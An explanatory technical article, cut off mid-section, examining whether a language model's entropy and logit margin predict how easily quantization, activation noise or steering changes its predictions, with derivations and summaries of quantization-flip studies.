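# Predictive uncertainty as a guide to where a language model's internals are fragile

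## Entropy, small disturbances and three meanings of fragile

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Predictive uncertainty is the spread of those probabilities. It is low when one token holds nearly all of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities to generate text.

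Most research on language models' uncertainty uses it to estimate whether an answer is correct. Engineers who compress models, researchers who edit their internal states and attackers who tamper with their inputs are concerned instead with how easily such changes alter a prediction. Where a model is unsure, a small disturbance should be enough to change what it writes, so uncertainty might show where its internals are fragile. This conjecture sounds almost obvious, partly because "uncertain" and "fragile" each have more than one meaning.

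### From the residual stream to a chosen token

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of". A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, first turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back, so the vector h after layer ℓ is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point:

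h(ℓ) = h(0) + Δh(1) + Δh(2) + … + Δh(ℓ)

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each position can draw information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last one, here "of", has access to the whole text. The model predicts the next token from that position.

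After the final layer, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Even a small open model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

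A small table can show the whole step if the vocabulary is cut to four tokens. The two right-hand columns show the same prediction after a disturbance lowers the logit of "tea" by 0.6 and raises the logit of "coffee" by 0.6.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Disturbed logit | Disturbed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3.0 | 0.644 | 2.4 | 0.391 |
| coffee | 2.0 | 0.237 | 2.6 | 0.477 |
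| water | 1.0 | 0.087 | 1.0 | 0.096 |
| soup | 0.0 | 0.032 | 0.0 | 0.035 |

A decoding method then picks the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the undisturbed model writes "tea" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and writes "tea" about 64 times in a hundred and "coffee" about 24 times. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "tea" rises to 0.865, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.455, though "tea" remains the most probable token at any temperature. A disturbance that shifts the probabilities changes the next token under greedy decoding only if it makes a different token the most probable, but any shift changes the odds under sampling.

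### Measuring uncertainty and change

The simplest measure of confidence is the top probability, 0.644 in the undisturbed example. The margin is the gap between the best and second-best tokens. In logits it is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, which is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A margin is ambiguous unless its unit is stated, because some papers instead use the difference between the probabilities, here 0.407. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses both versions for different purposes.

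Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The tea example has an entropy of 0.95 nats. The minimum is 0, when one token has all the probability, and the maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 1.39 nats for four equally likely tokens and about 11.9 for the 151,936 tokens of the Qwen model. If the logits had been 9, 2, 1 and 0, "tea" would have a probability of 0.9986 and the entropy would be about 0.012 nats. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy belongs to the distribution at a position, not to the token drawn from it, so the same word can appear twice in a text with quite different entropies. Their formula also includes the temperature, so two entropies are comparable only at the same temperature.

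Entropy and margin usually move together, but not always. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is only 0.69 nats, but the margin is zero, so a tiny disturbance can decide which token ranks first. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy rises to about 4.1 nats, but the margin is 6.9 logits. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is, so there is reason to prefer the margin for predicting which token will rank first.

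For comparing a distribution p with its disturbed version q, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. For the disturbance in the table, it is 0.14 nats. A smaller disturbance of the same kind, which moves the two logits by 0.2 each, gives 0.015 nats and leaves "tea" as the most likely token. KL divergence is asymmetric, and exchanging p and q in the table's example gives 0.15 instead of 0.14. Compression researchers conventionally put the original model first because they want to measure how far its predictions have moved. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that KL divergence is also unbounded, and becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under p. In exact arithmetic it cannot be negative,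 but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) describes low-precision calculations that return negative values.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well entropy picks out the fragile positions. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose two positions that changed under a disturbance had entropies of 1.2 and 0.3, and two that didn't change had entropies of 0.9 and 0.1. The changed position has the higher entropy in three of the four possible changed-unchanged pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

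AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the match between a stated probability and the frequency of the event. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the extreme case, in which a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has no calibration error but is useless for ranking.

### Why a distribution spreads out

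A model's prediction can be uncertain because several continuations are acceptable. "Alan Turing was" can be followed by "a", "born", "one" or "the", and each can lead to a true sentence. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no amount of further information improves on a 50% forecast.

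A model can also be unsure because it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. "Alan Turing was born in the year" has one correct ending, 1912, so a model that divides its probability among 1911, 1912 and 1913 has a gap in what it learned. More data or a helpful document in the prompt could reduce this uncertainty. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) treats aleatoric uncertainty as desirable because it keeps a model creative, and associates epistemic uncertainty with factual errors.

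Entropy rises in both cases and does not tell them apart. There is a standard way to split it, but the split requires many models, or at least many plausible settings θ of one model's weights. For an input x and output y,

H[y|x] = average over θ of H[y|x, θ] + I[y; θ|x]

The left side is the entropy of the pooled prediction. The average on the right is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between output and weights, measures disagreement among the models and is the epistemic part. Suppose two models each put 99% on a different year. Each has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, but the pooled prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The difference of 0.64 nats is epistemic. If both models instead give 50% to each year, the pooled entropy is still 0.69 nats, but the epistemic part is zero.

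Someone running a single language model sees only one of those two confident members, and its low entropy doesn't show that an equally good model would have named another year. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same limit in their own output-based score, saying that it appears to mix the two kinds of uncertainty and does not detect when a model is confidently wrong.

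The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not fixed either. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division a modelling convention, and Liang and colleagues explain why with an example from classification. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that had counted as irreducible becomes reducible. For a language model, the second feature might be additional context. "She poured herself a cup of" has many plausible continuations on its own, but far fewer after a paragraph about a teapot.

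### Ways to disturb a model

A perturbation is any change to the input, weights or activations whose effect on the output researchers measure. Four kinds are common in the literature.

Quantization stores a model's weights, activations or caches in fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit code can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of them, which adds a small error almost everywhere in the network.

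Activation noise is a random vector that an experimenter adds to the model's internal state, often the residual stream, while the model runs. It has no preferred direction, so it is a natural baseline for the other disturbances.

Patching and steering are deliberate edits to the same internal states. In activation patching, a researcher copies a state from one run into another and observes how far the output moves towards that of the first run. Steering adds a chosen vector to a state to push the output towards some behaviour or answer.

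Adversarial input is text that someone has chosen because it makes the model produce a wrong or forbidden output. The model itself is unchanged. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies milder, ordinary changes of wording (typos, synonyms, swapped words and shuffled order) that nobody has optimised to do damage.

All four affect the next token by changing the logits. Rounding error and noise push the logits in directions unrelated to which token ranks second, whereas a steering vector or an attack can push them directly toward one particular competing token. A margin that protects well against random pushes may give no protection against a directed one, so results for one kind of perturbation do not automatically carry over to another.

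### What fragile can mean

Papers on this subject use several standards for saying that a prediction changed. The weakest is a distribution shift at a token, where the next-token probabilities change by an amount usually measured with KL divergence. A stricter standard is a flip, where the top-ranked token or answer changes. The standard that matters to users is an outcome change, where the final answer differs or a model acting as an agent takes a different action, regardless of what happened at individual tokens. Felicio makes nearly the same distinctions for compressed models, separating how far a method shifts the distribution, how that shift changes token decisions, and how those decisions change answers.

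The three senses of "fragile" do not coincide even in a very short piece of arithmetic. A notebook costs 5 dollars and a pen costs 3, and Dana buys one notebook and four pens. The model writes, "First, the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. Adding the notebook gives 12 + 5 = 17." The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

At the opening word, the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to "First" and 0.49 to "The". A tiny disturbance swaps these probabilities. This is a flip, though the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The solution now begins "The pens cost" and still ends in 17.

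At the product, the model gives 0.98 to "12" and 0.02 to "7", which comes from adding instead of multiplying. A disturbance lowers the 0.98 to 0.70 and raises the 0.02 to 0.30. The KL divergence is 0.28 nats, more than three hundred times as large as at the opening word, but the top-ranked token does not flip. Greedy decoding therefore produces the same text. Under sampling, the model writes "7" three times in ten, and unless it corrects the error later, it goes on to 7 + 5 = 12 and the wrong total. The outcome can therefore change even when the top-ranked token stays the same. A somewhat stronger disturbance would make "7" the top-ranked token, and then greedy decoding would go wrong too.

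The fragile position is the opening word if we measure fragility by flips, but it is the product if we measure by KL divergence or by consequences. The undisturbed model was nearly certain at the product, with an entropy of about 0.1 nats.

To measure fragility in the first two senses, researchers often feed the original and the disturbed model the same preceding text at every step, a procedure called teacher forcing. Any difference at a position then comes from the disturbance itself, not from an earlier change in wording. However, teacher forcing cannot show an outcome change, because the disturbed model never continues from its own mistakes.

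The word "flip" is also used in different ways. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) popularized its use for a multiple-choice answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. Here, a change from one wrong option to another also counts. A changed answer is not always worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) divides flips in correctness into "drops", where the original model was right and the compressed one is wrong, and "leapfrogs", where the original was wrong and the compressed one is right.

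### The argument

The case for using uncertainty as a guide to fragility has three premises.

1. Uncertain positions are the sensitive ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) starts from a version of this idea, that quantization moves the items a model is unsure about. Part of it is simple arithmetic: a push of a given size on the logits overturns a narrow margin and not a wide one. The open part concerns what happens earlier, because a disturbance inside the network need not reach the logits with equal force at every position. The premise would be in trouble if disturbances of the same internal size changed confident predictions about as often as uncertain ones, or if the link held for random noise and broke down for directed pushes.

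2. Sensitive positions are the consequential ones. The term "forking token", which Wang and colleagues apply to high-entropy tokens, takes something like this for granted. It would be false if most flips merely exchanged one acceptable wording for another while the final answer stayed put, or if the changes that do ruin answers mostly began at tokens like the "12" above, where the model had little doubt. A test has to follow the text through to the end. Flip rates alone cannot settle the matter, since, as Felicio notes, they do not measure what a changed decision costs.

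3. Checking should therefore be concentrated where the model is uncertain. Here checking covers human review, automatic monitoring and the effort of interpreting a model's internals, as well as selective prediction, in which a system answers only the cases that a score rates as safe and abstains on the rest or passes them to someone else. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and a threshold on entropy flags 8 of those along with 99 correct ones. Reviewers then read 107 answers to find 8 errors, where a random 107 would have contained about one. That is a real gain, but it leaves two errors among the confident answers that nobody reads. The recommendation fails if those two are the ones that do the most harm, if an attacker can arrange for a bad output to look confident, or if another signal of similar cost, such as how much is at stake in the request, finds more of the damage for the same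 amount of reading. It can fail in these ways even if the other two premises are true on average.

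## Why uncertain predictions should move more easily: the mathematics

Suppose a disturbance somewhere in the network changes the logits by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, one for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting change in the probabilities depends only on these amounts and the original probabilities.

### From logits to KL divergence

Adding δᵢ to a token's logit multiplies its exponential by exp(δᵢ), so the disturbed distribution is

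qᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ)

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

KL(p‖q) = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

For small changes, exp(δ) is close to 1 + δ + δ²/2, and log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. The terms in δ cancel and the terms in δ² remain:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In matrix notation, the right-hand side is ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ is the matrix of all products pᵢpⱼ. Felicio uses the variance form for compressed models, while *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the matrix by differentiating the KL divergence twice.

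Disturbances matter only through their variance, so adding a constant to every logit has no effect, and a small change to the logit of a token with negligible probability has almost none. In the tea example, where two logits moved by 0.6 in opposite directions, the approximation gives 0.129 nats, while the true value is 0.144. If the two logits move by only 0.2, the error falls from about 10% to about 4%.

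With two tokens, of probabilities p and 1 − p, only the gap between their logits matters. If a disturbance changes that gap by d, the formula reduces to

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) d²

With token probabilities of 0.5/0.5, changing the logit gap by 0.5 gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.031 nats. At 0.99/0.01, the same change gives about 0.0012 nats, 25 times less. (The exact value at 0.99/0.01 is 0.0015 if the disturbance narrows the gap and 0.0011 if it widens it.) *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examines how token probabilities vary between batch sizes and GPUs, plots probability against logit gap for two tokens as an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), so it is steep in the middle, where the tokens are equally likely, and nearly flat at both ends.

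### The ceiling that entropy sets

Nobody knows the direction of a rounding error in advance, so it makes sense to average over directions. Let each δᵢ be an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average KL divergence is then

average KL ≈ ½ s² (1 − Σp²)

The factor 1 − Σp² is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of diag(p) − ppᵀ. It is also the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce different tokens. It equals 0.52 in the tea example and 0.0027 in the confident variant with logits of 9, 2, 1 and 0, so the same noise moves the confident prediction about 190 times less on average.

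Entropy puts a ceiling on this factor. For any probability p, −log p is at least 1 − p. Multiplying both sides by p and summing over all tokens gives

H = −Σ p log p ≥ Σ p(1 − p) = 1 − Σp²

The average KL divergence therefore cannot exceed about ½ s²H, with H in nats. If a model's entropy at some position is 0.01 nats, its prediction there cannot be very sensitive to small random changes in the logits, regardless of its vocabulary or which tokens share the remaining probability.

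High entropy allows high sensitivity but does not guarantee it. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 150,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.5 nats, well above the 0.95 nats of the tea example, because a long tail of unlikely tokens adds a lot to entropy. Yet 1 − Σp² is only 0.19, less than half the value for tea.

### When the top token changes

Probabilities shift smoothly, but a flip happens all at once, when a rival's logit overtakes the leader's. Let m be the margin in logits, and let the disturbance change it by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The leader loses its place when that change falls below −m. If the noise is Gaussian and does not depend on m, this happens with probability

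P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, derive the rule for reward models, which score candidate answers and prefer the higher score, and find that it somewhat overestimates how often quantization reverses those preferences.

A 0.55/0.45 prediction has a margin of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and flips 42% of the time at σ = 1. A 0.99/0.01 prediction has a margin of 4.6 and flips about twice in a million. The more confident prediction therefore flips nearly 200,000 times less often, whereas its KL divergence was only 25 times smaller. This protection weakens quickly as the noise grows. At σ = 2, the confident prediction flips about 1% of the time, while the close one goes only from 42% to 46%.

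The σ in this rule is the noise on the margin, not on each logit. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) considers independent noise of size s on every logit, which gives σ = s√2. With s = 1, the 0.99/0.01 prediction flips about six times in ten thousand, compared with twice in a million when σ = 1. Real disturbances often raise or lower both leading logits together, and the shared part cancels, which makes σ smaller. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to measure the noise on the margin directly.

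The assumption of zero mean also matters. Felicio examined narrow margins in 372 compressed or otherwise perturbed models, and the median share of changes that lowered the margin was 0.504. Steering vectors and attacks need not lower and raise margins equally often. If a directed push lowers the margin by b logits, the flip probability becomes Φ(−(m − b)/σ). With b = 3 and σ = 1, the 0.99/0.01 prediction flips 5.5% of the time. A push equal to that prediction's margin, about 4.6 logits, makes a flip as likely as not, however small the noise.

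Tokens other than the second-ranked one can also overtake the top token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that the top token changes if and only if some other token's logit gains more on the top token's logit than the original gap between them. The two-token rule considers only the second-ranked token, so it can underestimate flips when several tokens have logits close to the top token's.

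Over a whole text, nearly all flips come from positions whose margins are within a few σ of zero. Let ρ be the fraction of positions per logit of margin near zero. Summing the flip rule over these positions gives an expected flip rate of about 0.4ρσ. If ρ is 0.05 and σ is 0.2, about 0.4% of tokens change. Doubling the noise doubles this rate but quadruples the KL divergence, which depends on squared changes. Flips should therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL, and Felicio found that they do, up to an average KL of about 0.25 nats.

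### Equal entropy, unequal margins

Under the flip rule, the difference between entropy and margin can matter a lot. A distribution with 0.85 on one token and 0.025 on each of six others has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as a 0.5/0.5 split, but its margin is about 3.5 logits instead of zero.

At σ = 1, noise reverses the even split half the time. In the distribution led by a token at 0.85, each of the six rivals has about a 0.02% chance of overtaking the leader, so the flip rate is at most about 0.13%. Judged by entropy alone, the two distributions would seem equally fragile. *Precision on Demand* (2026), which raises the precision of a model's weights at uncertain steps, notes that a rule based on entropy alone or margin alone treats a two-token split differently from a flat distribution.

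Entropy also depends on the temperature, but the ratio m/σ does not. Dividing every logit by 2 halves both the margin and any noise already in the logits, so the flip probability stays the same.

The table compares these two distributions with a confident one and a flat one. Average sensitivity, 1 − Σp², governs the response to independent noise. Worst-case sensitivity measures the response to the most effective logit change of a fixed length.

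| Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Margin (logits) | Average sensitivity | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85, and six tokens at 0.025 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 tokens at 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

### Why a two-way tie is the most exposed

The length of a logit change δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Among all changes of length 1, the worst one maximises the variance of δ under p, and that maximum is the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that this eigenvalue never exceeds ½. A quantity that lies between a and b has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4. Two entries of a vector of length 1 can differ by at most √2, so (b − a)² is at most 2 and the variance is at most ½. The variance reaches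 ½ only when two tokens each have half of the probability and the disturbance pushes their logits in opposite directions.

The same matrix is the Jacobian of the softmax, the table of derivatives of each probability with respect to each logit. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the limit of ½ holds when length is measured in any ℓp norm. Many earlier analyses had used a limit of 1. With more than two tokens and Euclidean length, a model can approach the limit but not reach it, because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

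A distribution spread equally over 100 tokens is sensitive on average and prone to flips, but its worst-case sensitivity is only 0.01, one fiftieth of the value at a two-way tie. Each token holds just 1% of the probability, so a disturbance of length 1 must either concentrate on a few tokens with little probability or spread thinly over many. Average sensitivity is nearly twice as high as at the tie because independent noise disturbs all 100 logits at once, with a total length of about 10s. This noise also changes which token is most likely 99 times in 100.

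*Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) shows that worst-case sensitivity is no larger than the top probability and no larger than 1 − Σp², which is itself no larger than the entropy. Sensitivity is therefore low both for flat distributions, where the top probability is small, and for confident ones, where 1 − Σp² is small. Only a prediction with a few high-probability tokens can be highly sensitive to a change of fixed length in the worst direction, so worst-case sensitivity does not simply rise with entropy.

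### Disturbances inside the network

Quantization, activation noise and steering act on weights or on the residual stream, and later layers transform their effects before these reach the logits. Let δh be a small change to the stream at some layer. Let J be the Jacobian of everything between that layer and the final vector, and let W be the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. Then the logit change is approximately WJδh, and substituting it into the formula for KL divergence gives

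KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ Jᵀ Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W J δh

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, writes the product Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W as a covariance. Each token's row of W determines its logit, and the product measures how widely these rows spread when each is weighted by its token's probability. Picozzi injected small activation changes at three depths in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared the resulting KL divergence with the formula's prediction. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224 over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The formula describes small internal changes very well, at least in small models.

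Entropy constrains only diag(p) − ppᵀ, not W or J directly, so two positions with identical probabilities can have different Jacobians. At a 0.5/0.5 tie, a change of 0.1 in the logit gap produces a KL divergence of 0.0012 nats. At 0.99/0.01, a change of 0.5 produces nearly the same divergence. If the later layers amplified a disturbance five times as much at the confident position, the two positions would therefore be about equally sensitive in KL divergence. Changing the top prediction at the confident position would take far greater amplification, because the disturbance would have to close a logit gap of 4.6.

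General bounds on J are too loose to exclude such differences. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds an image classifier's sensitivity to its input by multiplying a softmax term by the squared Jacobian norms of all the layers. The softmax term is at most 2 max p(1 − p). (The printed theorem omits the 2, but the bound fails without it in a two-way tie, where the sensitivity is ½ and max p(1 − p) is only ¼.) In a network with a residual stream, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so its Jacobian norm enters the bound as 1 plus the norm of the added part. If that came to 1.2 in each of 32 layers, the product would be about 340, and its square more than 100,000. Confidence could not offset a factor that large. Real disturbances seldom line up with the most amplifying direction in every layer, so their actual growth has to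 be measured.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one such measurement. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's text and another computes the training updates. The two programs load the same weights but round and order their arithmetic differently, which acts as a natural disturbance. The paper compares the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that the two programs assigned to each sampled token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the size of the discrepancy hardly depended on confidence. Its spread changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p ranged over six orders of magnitude, and the rank correlation between discrepancy and uncertainty was −0.028.

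For this kind of disturbance, the layers before the softmax apparently produce log-odds changes of about the usual size for confident tokens, and the softmax turns them into small changes in probability. This supports using uncertainty as a guide to the effects of numerical noise, since differences in J do not seem to cancel the effect of diag(p) − ppᵀ. It does not establish the same for steering or adversarial input, where someone has chosen the direction of the disturbance.

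The discrepancies in Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, however, had a heavier tail than a Gaussian. Most were tiny, but some were large, usually where the two programs had sent a token to different subnetworks. An ordinary dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, showed no comparable tail. Heavy tails matter most for confident predictions. If one disturbance in a thousand were ten times the usual size, the flip rate of the 0.99/0.01 prediction at σ = 1 would rise from two in a million to about three in ten thousand, while that of a 0.55/0.45 prediction would barely change.

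### A measure that includes the unembedding

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, combine the softmax and the unembedding in a single score. They take the final vector h, the one that W turns into logits, and ask how large a change Δh it can absorb before the probability vector moves by more than a tolerance ε. To first order, the change in the probabilities is

Δp ≈ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W Δh

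The length of Δp is at most the length of Δh times the Frobenius norm of the matrix in front of it, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Keeping Δp below ε therefore requires Δh to be shorter than ε divided by that norm. Liu and colleagues call this limit the Token Constraint Bound and show that it equals

δ_TCB = ε / √(Σ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

where wᵢ is the unembedding vector of token i and μ = Σ pᵢwᵢ is the average vector, weighted by probability. A larger bound means a more stable prediction.

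With two tokens whose vectors are a distance D apart, the denominator becomes √2 p(1 − p)D. For a fixed D, greater confidence makes the bound about 25 times as large at 0.99/0.01 as at 0.5/0.5. The measure also accounts for D. If "tea" and "coffee" have nearly the same unembedding vector, any change to h shifts their logits almost equally and hardly alters the gap between them. If their vectors are far apart, the same change can alter the gap a great deal. Two predictions with identical probabilities can therefore differ in stability, which a measure based on probabilities alone cannot detect.

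The bound's relationship with uncertainty depends on the prompts, though. On 309 varied prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens, 1/Σp², so, oddly, flatter distributions scored as more stable. On 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, that correlation fell to 0.08, and the bound correlated with the logit margin instead, at 0.62.

The squared probabilities in the formula explain the result for flat distributions. Suppose n tokens are equally likely and their vectors all lie at a distance R from the average. The sum under the square root is then R²/n, so the bound grows as √n. But if random noise of size s disturbs every coordinate of h, the average KL divergence is about ½ s² Σ pᵢ‖wᵢ − μ‖², where the probabilities are not squared. For these tokens, that equals ½ s²R² for any n. A flat distribution is therefore stable in the sense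 that no single probability can change by much in absolute terms, but flatness doesn't reduce the KL divergence, and a very small change to h can still change the top token.

For the same reason, the bound does not give a safe distance from a flip. It is positive even at an exact tie, where an arbitrarily small change can reverse the ranking. The shortest distance h must move for a given rival to tie with the leader is their logit gap divided by ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖, where w₁ belongs to the leader and wⱼ to the rival. Liu and colleagues also set ε to 1 in all their experiments, although two probability vectors can never be more than √2 apart, so their values are useful for comparing predictions but not as literal safe radii. The calculation also leaves out J because it starts at the final vector, and a disturbance in an early layer may be much larger or smaller by the time it reaches that vector.

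Within these limits, the bound seems to contain information that confidence lacks. Liu and colleagues compared prompts chosen using the bound with prompts chosen for low perplexity, meaning that the model gave the correct answer a high probability. Average accuracy was similar, at 72% and 70%, but worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompts was 65% with the bound and 40% without it. A stable prompt can still produce wrong answers. On one arithmetic problem, adding the clarifying phrase "7 days" raised the bound from 8.2 to 47.0 and lowered accuracy from 100% to zero. Another version of the prompt produced a bound of more than 49,000, a margin of 11.3 logits and no correct answers.

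### Small error probabilities can multiply

When a model is confident, a disturbance is less likely to change its top token and produces a smaller KL divergence, but it can still multiply an unlikely token's probability several times. Shifting the log-odds by d in a token's favour multiplies its odds by exp(d), however confident the model was. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a shift of 2 towards the less likely one multiplies its odds by 7.4 and raises its probability to 6.9%. The other token still leads by 2.6 logits, and the KL divergence is only 0.04 nats. If both tokens start at 50%, the same shift produces a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, but the favoured token's probability rises only to 88%, which is less than double.

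*Beyond Reproducibility* concludes that numerical nondeterminism is an issue only for tokens with several competitors of similar score, which is reasonable for absolute changes in probability but not for relative ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, prove that if no logit error exceeds a small ε_max, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability p is at most about 2ε_max(1 − p). With ε_max = 0.1, a token at 0.99 can change by only about 0.2% of its value, while a token at 0.01 can gain about 22%. Sampling adds a further bias, because it draws an unlikely token more often when noise has inflated that token's probability.

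Random noise raises the average probability of an unlikely rival token even when upward and downward shifts in log-odds are equally likely. A shift of +1 takes a 1% rival to 2.7%, whereas a shift of −1 takes it only to 0.4%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, its average probability is about 1.6%. Over 200 such predictions, the expected number of times sampling picks a rival rises from 2 to 3.2. Under greedy decoding, the chance that noise changes even one of those 200 tokens would be about 1 in 2,000.

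## Quantization and rounding: which answers flip

Researchers can test the flip rule directly by running the same model on the same questions before and after quantization and counting the answers that change.

### How rounding reaches the logits

A simple quantizer splits each row of a weight matrix into groups of, for example, 128 weights. It divides the range between the smallest and largest weight in each group into equal steps and rounds every weight to the nearest step boundary. The range has 255 steps at 8 bits and 15 at 4 bits, so rounding errors are typically 17 times as large at 4 bits.

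*One Model, Two Precisions* applies this method to Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy changes 5.0% of the original model's answers. Compared with that 8-bit copy, a 6-bit copy changes 15.8% of the answers, a 4-bit copy 50.6% and a 3-bit copy 74.3%. Quantization usually affects larger models much less.

The rounding error in each weight is fixed, but its effect on the logits depends on the activations the weight multiplies, so the logits shift differently for every input. Across many inputs, these shifts resemble random noise. Adding Gaussian noise of the same overall size as the 4-bit errors to five copies of the model changed between 45% and 68% of the answers, a range that includes the percentage changed by rounding.

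### The first reports

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* compared compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with their originals. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4 bits. Answers changed more often when the two most likely options had similar probabilities.

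The same pattern helps explain why accuracy barely moved. The average gap between the two best options was 0.758 when this model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The model had more right answers than wrong ones, but the right answers flipped less often, so losses and gains nearly cancelled.

Also in 2024, Proskurina, Brun, Metzler and Velcin published *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* According to the summary in *One Model, Two Precisions*, they found that 4-bit rounding with GPTQ, a widely used method, lowered the probability that models gave to the correct answer, especially on questions where the full-precision model was already unsure. The softmax alone would produce much the same pattern if rounding disturbed the logits equally on every question. The finding therefore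 links uncertainty to sensitivity, but it doesn't show that anything inside the network is less stable when the model is unsure.

### Flips by confidence in two decision models

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. It tested two models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). Both choose one option from a fixed list, such as a list of 77 intents that a bank customer's message might express. The test set had 31,275 public questions from 12 tasks.

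The study used two 8-bit formats, Q8_0 and FP8, and two 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M and NVFP4. FP8 and NVFP4 round activations as well as weights. The table compares each quantized version with the original 16-bit model.

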